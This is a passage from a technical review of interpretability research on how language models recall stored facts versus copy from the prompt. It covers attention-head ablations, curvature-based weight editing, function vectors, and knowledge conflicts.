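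Removing parametric heads barely harms answers from a passage, but removing in-context heads makes the model lose some closed-book answers as well as answers from the passage. A model can therefore lose much of its ability to recall and still copy, but some of the heads it needs for copying also help it recall. This imbalance would arise if copying and recall shared early steps.

### Reading the question and retrieving the answer

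Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute the imbalance to in-context heads that process the question. To find these heads, they summed the relevance of each head's attention weights separately over the question tokens and the answer tokens in the passage. Heads with high relevance on the question are task heads, and those with high relevance on the answer are retrieval heads.

In Llama, removing 20 in-context heads did about as much harm as removing 100 of Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads, which a test based only on attention selects for copying word for word. The task heads may also explain this difference, because a model that can't work out what it is being asked won't find the answer, even if its copying heads still work.

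In all three models, in-context heads are concentrated in the middle layers and parametric heads in the early and late layers. Relevance to the question peaks in the middle layers, and relevance to the answer in the passage peaks in later ones. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that early parametric heads add stored knowledge to the words of the question, middle layers identify the information requested, and late heads extract the answer from either the passage or memory. The heads' positions fit this sequence, but the ablations don't test the order of the steps.

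They did test what each type of head can do, using short biographies of 4,255 people that include a birth date, a birthplace, an occupation and a place of education:

- For task heads, they recorded the heads' outputs on a question such as where a person studied. They then inserted these outputs after another person's biography, with no question in the prompt. After a biography of Tim Berners-Lee, the models replied that he had studied at The Queen's College.
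- For parametric heads, they recorded outputs on an unfinished statement about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. With outputs from "John Backus was born in", Llama answered a question about Helena Bonham Carter's occupation with "computer scientist", which was Backus's occupation.
- For retrieval heads, they placed the title of a famous poem at a random point in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The models then reproduced the title.

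The table gives the score for the expected answer, with the score for random heads in brackets:

| Heads | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 94.8 (18.0) | 88.5 (9.5) | 88.0 (7.5) |
| Parametric | 38.8 (6.7) | 44.0 (13.0) | 34.8 (6.8) |
| Retrieval | 93.5 (15.9) | 97.0 (8.6) | 87.4 (3.9) |

The scores for random heads are above zero partly because the models sometimes repeat the biography, which contains the answer.

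These interventions are strong, since the researchers multiplied the inserted outputs by 2 or 3 in most cases and the attention scores on the poem titles by 1,000. The results therefore show what the heads can do, but only the ablations show that the model depends on them.

The task heads, which interpret the question, also don't all belong to the in-context set. In Gemma, some of them score as parametric. When Kahardipraja and colleagues used only the task heads that were also strong in-context heads, Gemma's score on birth dates fell from 99% to 22%, and Llama's fell from 97% to 77%.

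The task heads found with questions also failed to make the models translate, so they do not work for every kind of instruction. Applying the same procedure to an instruction to translate into German identified 15 other heads. Inserting the outputs of these heads made Llama translate from Spanish into French almost as well as an explicit request did.

### Telling a copied answer from a recalled one

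Accuracy doesn't distinguish true answers that a model copied from those it recalled, so Kahardipraja and colleagues tried to determine an answer's source from the activity of the retrieval heads. They applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last position to measure how strongly the head promotes the predicted token. They then trained a linear classifier on these scores to predict whether the token came from the passage or from memory.

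Given one copied answer and one recalled answer chosen at random, the classifier gave the copied one the higher score 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The heads' attention also identified the exact position of the copied word in 84% to 97% of cases. Retrieval heads are evidently much more active when the model uses the passage.

But all the training examples came from passages that contradict the model's memory. The researchers needed the contradiction to label the examples, because otherwise the copied and recalled answers would be the same. With a true passage about Poland, retrieval heads might promote "Warsaw" while other components recall it. High activity in these heads would then show that copying occurred, but not that the answer depended on it.

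### Attention heads that recall

Removing the parametric heads, a small set of attention heads, greatly reduces closed-book accuracy but leaves open-book accuracy almost intact. Removing heads might harm closed-book answers just because a model needs attention to read the question, but that should harm open-book answers too. The parametric heads must therefore do something specific to recall, so attention does more than handle the context, and feed-forward layers don't hold all the machinery for memory.

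This rules out assigning memory to feed-forward layers alone, but it doesn't show that the heads store facts. Suppose early feed-forward layers add "Warsaw" to the vector at "Poland", as Geva, Bastings and colleagues' account of recall proposes. A late head that moves "Warsaw" to the last position would then have high relevance when the prompt contains no passage, and removing it would lose the answer. The head would count as parametric even if its weights contained nothing about Poland.

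Kahardipraja and colleagues describe parametric heads as storing relational knowledge, but inserting the heads' outputs also doesn't show whether the facts come from the heads' own weights or from the vectors they read. In one example, the original statement was about John Backus's birthplace, yet the inserted outputs led to his occupation when the new question asked for it. The outputs therefore carry several facts about a person, or at least enough information to identify him, and later steps select what the question requires.

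In a further test, the researchers took the outputs of the top 50 parametric heads on statements and inserted them into questions about the same attribute, then repeated this with the top 100. With the larger set, Llama's score for dates of birth rose from 13% to 37%, while its score for places of birth stayed at about 50%. The researchers suspect that different parametric heads handle different kinds of knowledge, which would also explain why these heads had the weakest results in the earlier test. However, using 100 heads gave worse results than using 50 in some cases, such as Gemma's answers about education.

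To distinguish storing a fact from delivering it, researchers would have to alter the feed-forward outputs that the heads read and check whether the heads still supply the right fact. Kahardipraja and colleagues examined only attention heads and did not establish how they interact with feed-forward layers.

### Removing rarely used weights

Deleting a whole layer removes everything it does, including functions that recall and copying may share. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead removed the parts of feed-forward weight matrices that matter for relatively few inputs. They wanted to stop a model from reciting its training text, but they also measured how the edit affected its answers to closed-book and open-book questions.

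The method uses the curvature of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Curvature is high in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the loss rise steeply. It tends to be high for a single memorised passage, because a small change to the weights that produce the passage can break the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 1,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every passage. Their averages are 0.1 and 1, so the loss is flatter on average in the direction used for memorisation.

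To find such directions in a weight matrix $W$, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. They recorded the inputs $a$ to the matrix and the gradients $g$ at its output, which measure how sensitive the loss is to changes there. They then computed the averages of $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$. The eigenvectors $v_j$ of the first are the main patterns in the inputs, and the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the second are the output directions to which the loss is sensitive. With these, they rewrote the matrix as a sum:

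$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

The estimated curvature of each component is $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of $u_i$ and $v_j$. It is high if the input pattern is common and the loss depends strongly on the output direction. The edit keeps just enough of the highest-curvature components to make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest.

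For example, if the two values of $\lambda$ are 4 and 1, and the two values of $\mu$ are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. The first component makes up 60% of that total, so an edit that keeps 60% deletes the other three.

Merullo and colleagues applied the 60% threshold to layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They edited the matrices that receive each feed-forward layer's input, which correspond to the keys in the description of these layers as key-value memories. The effects varied widely by task:

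| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The comparison includes TriviaQA both without a source and with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. Damaging feed-forward weights again harms recall more than it harms answers from the prompt, this time with factual questions and a more recent model.

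The edit also makes the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) from 19.0 to 22.8. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern of losses, although general damage of this kind would be expected to affect hard tasks first. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, the model's score on mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8% after the edit, while its score on computer science questions, which were also hard for it, barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.3%. This is better evidence against the difficulty explanation than the capitals experiment could provide.

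How strongly each task uses the deleted components also helps predict the losses. In the three edited layers, memorised text activated the low-curvature components about 1.6 times as strongly as open-book science questions did. Activation on arithmetic and closed-book trivia questions was closer to the level for memorised text.

The losses in arithmetic show that the edit doesn't separate recalled facts from everything else. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until it had to add 20, 80 and 160 sheep, then gave 220 instead of 260. Its reply already contained all three numbers but not their sum. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised sums like this or calculates them with weights that few other tasks use. In either case, the edit removes weights with narrow uses, and some facts depend on those weights.

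*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, in which the company Goodfire explains its own work, acknowledges that the edit can be "heavy-handed" and can miss some memorised text. The researchers chose which layers to edit by how well editing them suppressed recitation. The 14% to 26% loss in closed-book accuracy is therefore a side effect of editing three layers, and doesn't measure how much factual recall depends on feed-forward layers overall. The researchers didn't edit the attention weights, so the experiment can't show whether a similar edit to those weights would harm copying more than recall.

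The average drop in accuracy on closed-book questions also hides large differences between facts. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 factual relations and roughly ordered them by how often the related names occur together in training text. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by only a few points or not at all. Accuracy on companies and their chief executives, among the rarest, fell by 78% of its original value. The ordering is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. But if frequency is the cause, the edit might barely affect recall of a well-known fact such as Poland's capital, and a test that uses only famous capitals would miss most of the damage.

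## How examples in the prompt select what is recalled

The word "Poland" could lead to Warsaw, Polish or the złoty, and a model may have all three available before it selects one. A question about the capital of Poland specifies the relation, but if the prompt contains only pairs, such as "Somalia: Mogadishu, Egypt: Cairo, Poland:", the model has to infer the relation from the examples. Even an abstractive task therefore uses information from the prompt, although its answer comes from the weights.

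In 2023, two groups found that a model condenses the relation between the example inputs and outputs into a vector at the last position of the prompt, and that this vector can make the model apply the same relation when the prompt contains no examples.

### Separating the examples from the question

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two steps:

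$$\theta = \mathcal{A}(S), \qquad \text{answer} = f(x;\, \theta)$$

Here $S$ is the set of examples and $x$ is the question. The step $\mathcal{A}$ turns the examples into a task vector $\theta$ without using the question, and $f$ computes the answer from $\theta$ and the question without using the examples again. The architecture doesn't guarantee this division, because every layer can attend to both the examples and the question.

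To test this, the researchers ran the model twice. The first prompt might read "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is a dummy question. They recorded the residual stream at the last arrow after some middle layer. The second prompt was only "Corn →", and they replaced the residual stream at its arrow with the recorded vector. If the model answers "Yellow", the vector must have supplied the task, since the second prompt contains no examples, but it can't have supplied the answer, since the first prompt doesn't mention corn.

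Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompts with examples. Without the vector, the models reached only 10% to 20%. Under the formal criterion in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a task vector has formed if inserting it gives performance close to that of the examples and better than that of the bare question. Hendel and colleagues' vectors met this criterion in every model.

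In an ordinary prompt, the later layers could still consult the examples. The researchers therefore kept examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another:

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the first task, without insertion | Accuracy on the second task, with insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
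| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly followed the vector and ignored the examples. The task in the second row is extractive, so a task vector can also determine which word a model copies.

Hendel and colleagues don't explain how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples. If so, what the pairs have in common would add up, while details specific to Somalia or Egypt would partly cancel out.

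### Finding the heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues began with a similar observation. They averaged GPT-J's residual stream at layer 12 over many antonym prompts and added the average to prompts without examples, after which the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible, inserting each head's average output over correct prompts into prompts with shuffled answers. If this raises the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.10 to 0.18, for example, the head's effect is 0.08. The researchers averaged the effects over many prompts and then over all tasks. With some invented numbers:

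| Head | Capitals | Antonyms | Plurals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Head A ranks first, although head B matters more for capitals. The procedure therefore favours heads that take part in many tasks. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs $\bar a^t$ of the top-ranked heads $\mathcal{A}$:

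$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^t$$

Todd and colleagues used the same 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads for every task. The vector differs between tasks because these heads produce different outputs when the examples show capitals than when they show plurals. From the last position, the heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "Mogadishu" and "Cairo".

The researchers added the vectors at about a third of the way through each model and averaged the accuracy over six tasks:

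| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The tests included only questions that the model answered correctly with ten good examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but when given the vector for capitals, it continues with Amsterdam.

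Testing every head on corrupted prompts takes a lot of computation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead selects heads by how far their outputs deviate from a predicted average. This method requires only one run per prompt and no corrupted prompts. When the researchers repeated the selection on different sets of prompts, at least seven of the ten chosen heads stayed the same.

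### What a function vector contains

Adding a function vector works in the early and middle layers, but its effect drops sharply in the late ones. If the vector pushed directly towards the answer, it should still work there, so Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers further computation in later layers.

Merullo and colleagues' vector for capitals, $o_{\text{city}}$, instead comes from a feed-forward layer and turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" when added in the last quarter of GPT-2 Medium. The two vectors could belong to successive steps, in which attention heads signal that a capital is needed and late feed-forward layers then produce something like $o_{\text{city}}$. This is a conjecture that combines separate experiments on different models.

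A function vector can't always work as a fixed step from one word to another. With antonyms, if adding $v$ to "hot" gives "cold", and adding it to "cold" gives "hot", then $2v = 0$ and $v$ does nothing. Yet the function vector for antonyms produced the right word in 48.2% of prompts without examples, so the later layers must treat "hot" and "cold" differently.

When Todd and colleagues decoded the vector for capitals as if it were a prediction, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The vector might therefore work just by making all capital cities more likely, leaving the word "Poland" to favour Warsaw among them. To check, the researchers built new vectors that reproduced only the 100 most likely tokens of the originals:

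| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% |

Promoting the right kind of word accounts for much of the effect on the capital cities task but very little on capitalisation and antonyms, so the vectors for those two tasks must carry other information about the task.

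### Choosing a word and transforming it

A prompt can require a model to choose a word from the text and then recall something about it. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might have to copy the first item, copy the last, or name the capital of either. Todd and colleagues tried to build a vector for the capital of the last country from the vectors for the other three tasks:

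$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

If each vector is the sum of a part for the position and a part for the operation, "first" and "copy" cancel out and leave "last" and "capital". They tested this on GPT-J with several operations:

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Its own vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
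| Capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

When the task was to name the capital of the last item, the combined vector did almost twice as well as ten examples in the prompt. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may be separate components of a task. Copying the last item would then need only selection, and naming its capital would add a transformation. This would fit with recall and copying sharing their early steps. But the method did poorly on translation and antonyms, so the two components can't be separated this cleanly for every task.

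### Do induction heads or function-vector heads matter more?

Function-vector heads attend to the answers in earlier examples, as induction heads do before copying an answer. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two types of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to identify function-vector heads and 19 other tasks to measure the effect of removing heads.

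In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is 20 heads, so an overlap of 15% means three heads. Still, a typical head from either group scored higher on the other group's measure than 90% to 95% of all heads in its model. Many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads, which may explain why the two scores are correlated.

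Heads' induction scores and function-vector scores are correlated, which makes ablation harder to interpret. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on prompts with ten examples fell more than when they removed random heads. But some of the removed heads also had high function-vector scores, and removing those could have caused the drop.

They therefore repeated the test with a method they call exclusion. To remove 50 induction heads, for instance, they excluded the top 2% of function-vector heads and removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores among the rest. They did the reverse for function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large loss, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest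 model, the two types mattered about equally.

This result conflicts with the 2022 study *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which attributed most in-context learning to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to how in-context learning was measured. The earlier study used the token-loss difference, which compares a model's prediction error (loss) early and late in a long text. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the difference is 0.5, so the model predicts better with more context. In models with over 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning by this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew.

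The two measures probably give different results because they depend on different abilities. Long texts repeat names and phrases, so a model that copies them will predict later tokens better. In a list of countries and capitals, the answer for Poland doesn't appear earlier, so copying from the examples can only produce a wrong city. Few-shot accuracy on such tasks tests whether the model can identify the relation and recall the answer.

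The comparison also favours function-vector heads because the researchers chose them by their effect on few-shot answers and then measured few-shot answers. Using different tasks for the two steps reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The result also doesn't mean that induction heads are unnecessary for extractive tasks. When Feucht and colleagues removed the heads that copy single tokens, Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat random text.

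### Retrieval and understanding in three architectures

If function vectors select what a model recalls, they might matter less for tasks that don't depend on stored facts. Wang and colleagues tested this with 17 retrieval datasets, such as capitals, currencies and translations, and 16 understanding datasets. They also asked whether other architectures use function vectors, so their models, all with about one to one and a half billion parameters, included three types:

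- Transformers, such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.
- State-space models, Mamba and Mamba2, which have no attention. They carry information forward in an internal state that they update token by token.
- Hybrids that contain both kinds of component. Zamba2 places an attention layer after every six Mamba2 layers, while Hymba runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer.

The researchers scored every head with Todd and colleagues' method, treating the parts of a state-space layer as heads. A few heads had consistently large effects for retrieval, while the effects for understanding were more spread out. The top heads for the two classes overlapped little in most models. The exception was Mamba, which has only one head per layer and therefore few heads to choose from.

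Wang and colleagues then added the heads' average outputs to prompts without examples. This improved retrieval in most models, but its effect on understanding varied, and it made Qwen2.5 worse. Replacing the heads' outputs with an average gave consistent results. They conclude that function vectors can account for in-context learning on the retrieval datasets but are not central to the understanding datasets.

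This does not directly test recall against copying, because nearly all the understanding datasets are classification tasks, such as deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing. The scoring method may also be less sensitive for these tasks. With only two labels, the model still gives the correct one a fair probability when the examples are shuffled, which leaves less probability for any head to restore. The list tasks of Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues are closer to extractive tasks, and in those the vectors did control what the model copied.

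The architectures differed mainly in where the task information was. In the hybrids, the function-vector heads were mostly in the attention layers, even though Zamba2 has 2,368 Mamba2 heads and only 192 attention heads. But in Hymba, adding the outputs of attention heads alone didn't match the effect of adding the outputs of both kinds of head.

Mamba also responded to the added outputs, but Mamba2 hardly did. Ablating Mamba2's top heads still caused losses similar to those in other models, so these heads matter for something other than carrying the task in this form. Wang and colleagues suspect that each of Mamba2's many heads is too small to hold enough information about a task. Mamba2 can still learn from examples. When the researchers consistently swapped the labels in the understanding datasets, so that the model had to answer "non-hate" instead of "hate", all the models picked up the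 new pairing to some extent.

### Vectors that depend on the prompt's format

If a function vector represents "antonym", it should be similar across all prompts that show antonyms. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared vectors for seven relations in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts had three formats: English word pairs, French or Spanish word pairs, and English multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. In the larger Llama model, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so the relation must account for only a small part of each vector.

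The researchers then looked for heads that represent the relation regardless of format. For each head, they checked whether its outputs across all 1,050 prompts were more similar for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations. They added up the outputs of the best heads and called the result a concept vector. These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the two sets were almost entirely different. The top 20 heads of each kind had between zero and four in common.

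To compare the two vectors, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two translations from English into French. In one case the last word was "salty", and Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. The researchers added a vector for antonyms and recorded which token's probability rose most:

| Prompts that supplied the vector | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
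|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet", by 56 points | "sweet", by 49 points |
| French pairs | "su", by 31 points | "sweet", by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, by 53 points | "sweet", by 35 points |

"Su" is presumably the start of *sucré*, French for "sweet". The function vector carried both the format and the relation, and the multiple-choice version mainly made the model start an answer such as "(d)". The concept vector gave the same answer each time, but it had little effect on prompts without examples, so it can only strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows. The function vector can also introduce a relation, and its heads were still the ones with causal effects when the researchers patched activations from one format into another.

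This narrows the claim that function vectors are portable. Todd and colleagues had tried 20 other templates, and the vectors still gave an average accuracy of 40.0% without examples, compared with 6.2% for the model without the vectors. Those templates changed the words and punctuation around the pairs but kept the pairs, a smaller change than switching to multiple choice. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction method from examples to other kinds of task prompt. Opiełka and colleagues cite it as evidence that different ways of prompting produce different task representations.

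The finding also complicates Bu and colleagues' theory that a model retrieves a single vector for "capital city" and adds it to the country's vector. Opiełka and colleagues argue that the retrieved vector must depend on the format as well as the relation.

### Heads that oppose the correct answer

An attention head that responds to the examples doesn't necessarily help the model follow them. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models examples of a hidden rule. One prompt was "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The rule is to answer A when the two numbers add up to more than 7, so the correct answer is A.

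Wang first selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples. Wang then changed the rule while keeping the question the same, and measured whether each head moved the prediction towards the correct label (a "writer") or away from it (a "canceller"). Both kinds appeared in all six combinations of model and type of rule.

In the smallest model, the effects of the two groups can cancel out. On rules like the one above, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. Removing both groups together had no effect on average, so ablating only the combined set would have made these heads seem unimportant.

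Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six cases. However, the models started at only 55% to 61% on two-choice questions, not far above chance. The gains also depend on the type of ablation. When Wang instead replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points, and doing the same to the writers improved accuracy on one type of rule.

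A canceller is a head that opposes the correct answer in one task, but it may be useful in another. In the smallest model, removing one group of cancellers lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56. On country capitals, removing the cancellers still slightly raised the logit of the correct city.

It isn't clear how many of these heads belong to function vectors in the original sense. Todd and colleagues keep the heads that most increase the probability of the correct answer on average, which should exclude heads that consistently reduce it. Wang selected heads differently and acknowledges that the overlap between the two sets is unknown.

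### Applying a new rule to a stored answer

In the tasks about capitals and antonyms, the examples select a relation that the model already knows. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task where recalling a known relation isn't enough. Their prompts contain false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The model knows from training that the sum is 6, but the pattern in the examples gives 7. In the main test, the answer that fit the pattern never appeared among the answers in the examples, so the model couldn't copy it from the prompt.

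All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to do this to some extent, and they improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight. To find out how, Ye and colleagues compared runs of Gemma-2 9B on false and true sums. They replaced activations along particular connections in the first run with those from the second, and looked for replacements that changed the answer from 7 back to 6. Three groups of attention heads stood out:

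1. At each answer in the examples, some heads attend to the "=" before it. The researchers think the model has already worked out "2" for "1+1" at that point, and that these heads register the mismatch with the "3" that follows.
2. At the final "=", other heads attend to the answers in the examples and add the "+1". The researchers call these function induction heads, because the arrangement resembles the induction circuit but carries an operation instead of a token.
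3. Heads in the last two layers appear to combine this with the rest of the prediction.

With 16 examples, Gemma gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the outputs from true sums, Gemma gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. Gemma therefore still computes the ordinary answer, and the function induction heads modify it.

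No single head contains the whole rule. Ye and colleagues added individual head outputs to a simple prompt, "2=2" followed by "3=", where the obvious answer is 3:

| Head | General effect on input $x$ | Effect when $x$ is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 39, head 7 | Promotes $x + 1$ | Raises 4 |
| Layer 32, head 1 | Promotes digits above $x$ | Raises 4 to 9 |
| Layer 28, head 6 | Suppresses $x - 1$ | Lowers 2 |
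| Layer 24, head 9 | Suppresses $x$ | Lowers 3 |

Together with five others, these heads make 4 the favoured answer. Their combined output works much like a function vector, but in Llama 2 7B none of them is among the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found. The function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads are all before layer 20. The later position makes sense if the model has to finish the addition before it can change the result.

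The same six heads in Gemma also contribute to other tasks that involve a shift. One task uses multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. In its examples, each answer is the letter after the correct one, such as B instead of A, so the model has to recall the correct answer before shifting it. Replacing the six heads' outputs made the model give the unshifted answer much more often, but it still gave some shifted answers, so other components must also contribute. The researchers studied only rules that shift a number or a letter and did not work out what the feed-forward layers contribute.

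The mechanism also has trouble with rules that apply only under certain conditions. In base 8, which has no digits 8 or 9, 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41, but 60 + 16 is 76 in both systems. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma seems to start from the ordinary sum and sometimes add 2. It could infer this adjustment from the examples, but usually not when to apply it. It adjusted 7% of the sums that needed no adjustment, and failed to adjust correctly more than 80% of the sums that needed one.

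## What happens when the prompt contradicts memory

A false statement in the prompt can show whether a model is copying or recalling. If the prompt states that the capital of Poland is Lima, the answer "Lima" has to come from the prompt and "Warsaw" from the weights. If the prompt gave the true capital, copying and recall would both produce "Warsaw". Researchers call a contradiction between the prompt and the model's memory a knowledge conflict.

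The test only works if the model knows the fact. A model that never learned who wrote a novel has no memory to override, so it will repeat any author the prompt names. The reply also shows only the final answer, and a model that says "Lima" may still have recalled "Warsaw" in an earlier layer. Finally, the contradiction could change how the model processes the prompt. A false statement might cause it to suppress its memory or discount the passage, neither of which is necessary when the passage is true. How a model handles "Lima" is therefore uncertain evidence of how it handles a prompt that correctly says "Warsaw".

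### Heads that favour one source

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick tested whether models copy a false capital from the prompt or recall the one they memorised. They paired 248 countries with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, each stating a false capital and then asking for the country's capital. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models gave the memorised capital more often when the country was common in the training text, and larger models did so more often overall. Models were also more likely to copy a rare false capital, such as Palikir in Micronesia, than a common one, such as Beijing.

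To find the heads involved, the researchers calculated how much each head's output adds to the logit of the memorised city and subtracted what it adds to the logit of the city in the prompt. Heads with a consistently positive difference are memory heads, and those with a consistently negative one are in-context heads. The researchers then multiplied the output of one memory head in Pythia-1.4b by −0.7, which raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86% and reduced memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

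A negative multiplier makes the head suppress the memorised city. This is a stronger change than removing the head, so the result doesn't show how much the model normally depends on it. Increasing memorised answers was harder, and strengthening the same head raised them only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough because feed-forward layers also store facts.

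The memory head's weights mostly promote geographical words. When the researchers applied the same change to questions about other subjects, such as which company developed a product, both kinds of answer became less frequent and more replies were invalid. The head therefore seems to supply geographical facts rather than control whether the model answers from memory in general. That would make it similar to the parametric heads that Kahardipraja and colleagues found by comparing open-book and closed-book answers.

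Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, described how models handle such prompts as a competition between recalling a fact and repeating the prompt. They traced both answers through the model's components and found positions where changing the attention controls the strength of one mechanism. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, including the specialised heads and the dominant role of attention layers. They found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B, which is close in size to Pythia 6.9B, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

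Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, searched for memory heads and context heads in models up to Llama 2 13B. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that traces effects along particular connections. They then pruned one group so that the model would rely on the source the other group favoured. Pruning this way assumes that a head favours the same source in every prompt.

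### Heads that change sides

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested that assumption by changing how strongly the prompt supports the false answer. In a substitution conflict, the prompt contains one false sentence. In a coherent conflict, it contains a whole paragraph of persuasive evidence for the same falsehood. They removed individual heads from a small Gemma model and measured the change in the probability of the false answer. These four heads had the largest effects in substitution conflicts:

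| Head removed | One false sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With one false sentence, removing any of the four makes the false answer more likely, as one would expect of memory heads. With the persuasive paragraph, removing either of the last two makes it less likely, so they now support the prompt. (Li and colleagues attach the labels the other way round in their discussion, but the reversal is the same.)

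Removing whole layers had no more consistent an effect. It raised the probability of the true answer in every condition for only six of the model's 26 attention layers and one of its feed-forward layers.

Removing too many heads at once weakened the effect. Under the persuasive paragraph, the original model gave the target answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten gave only 0.14, although each of the ten helped when removed alone. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to later heads behaving differently once an early head is missing.

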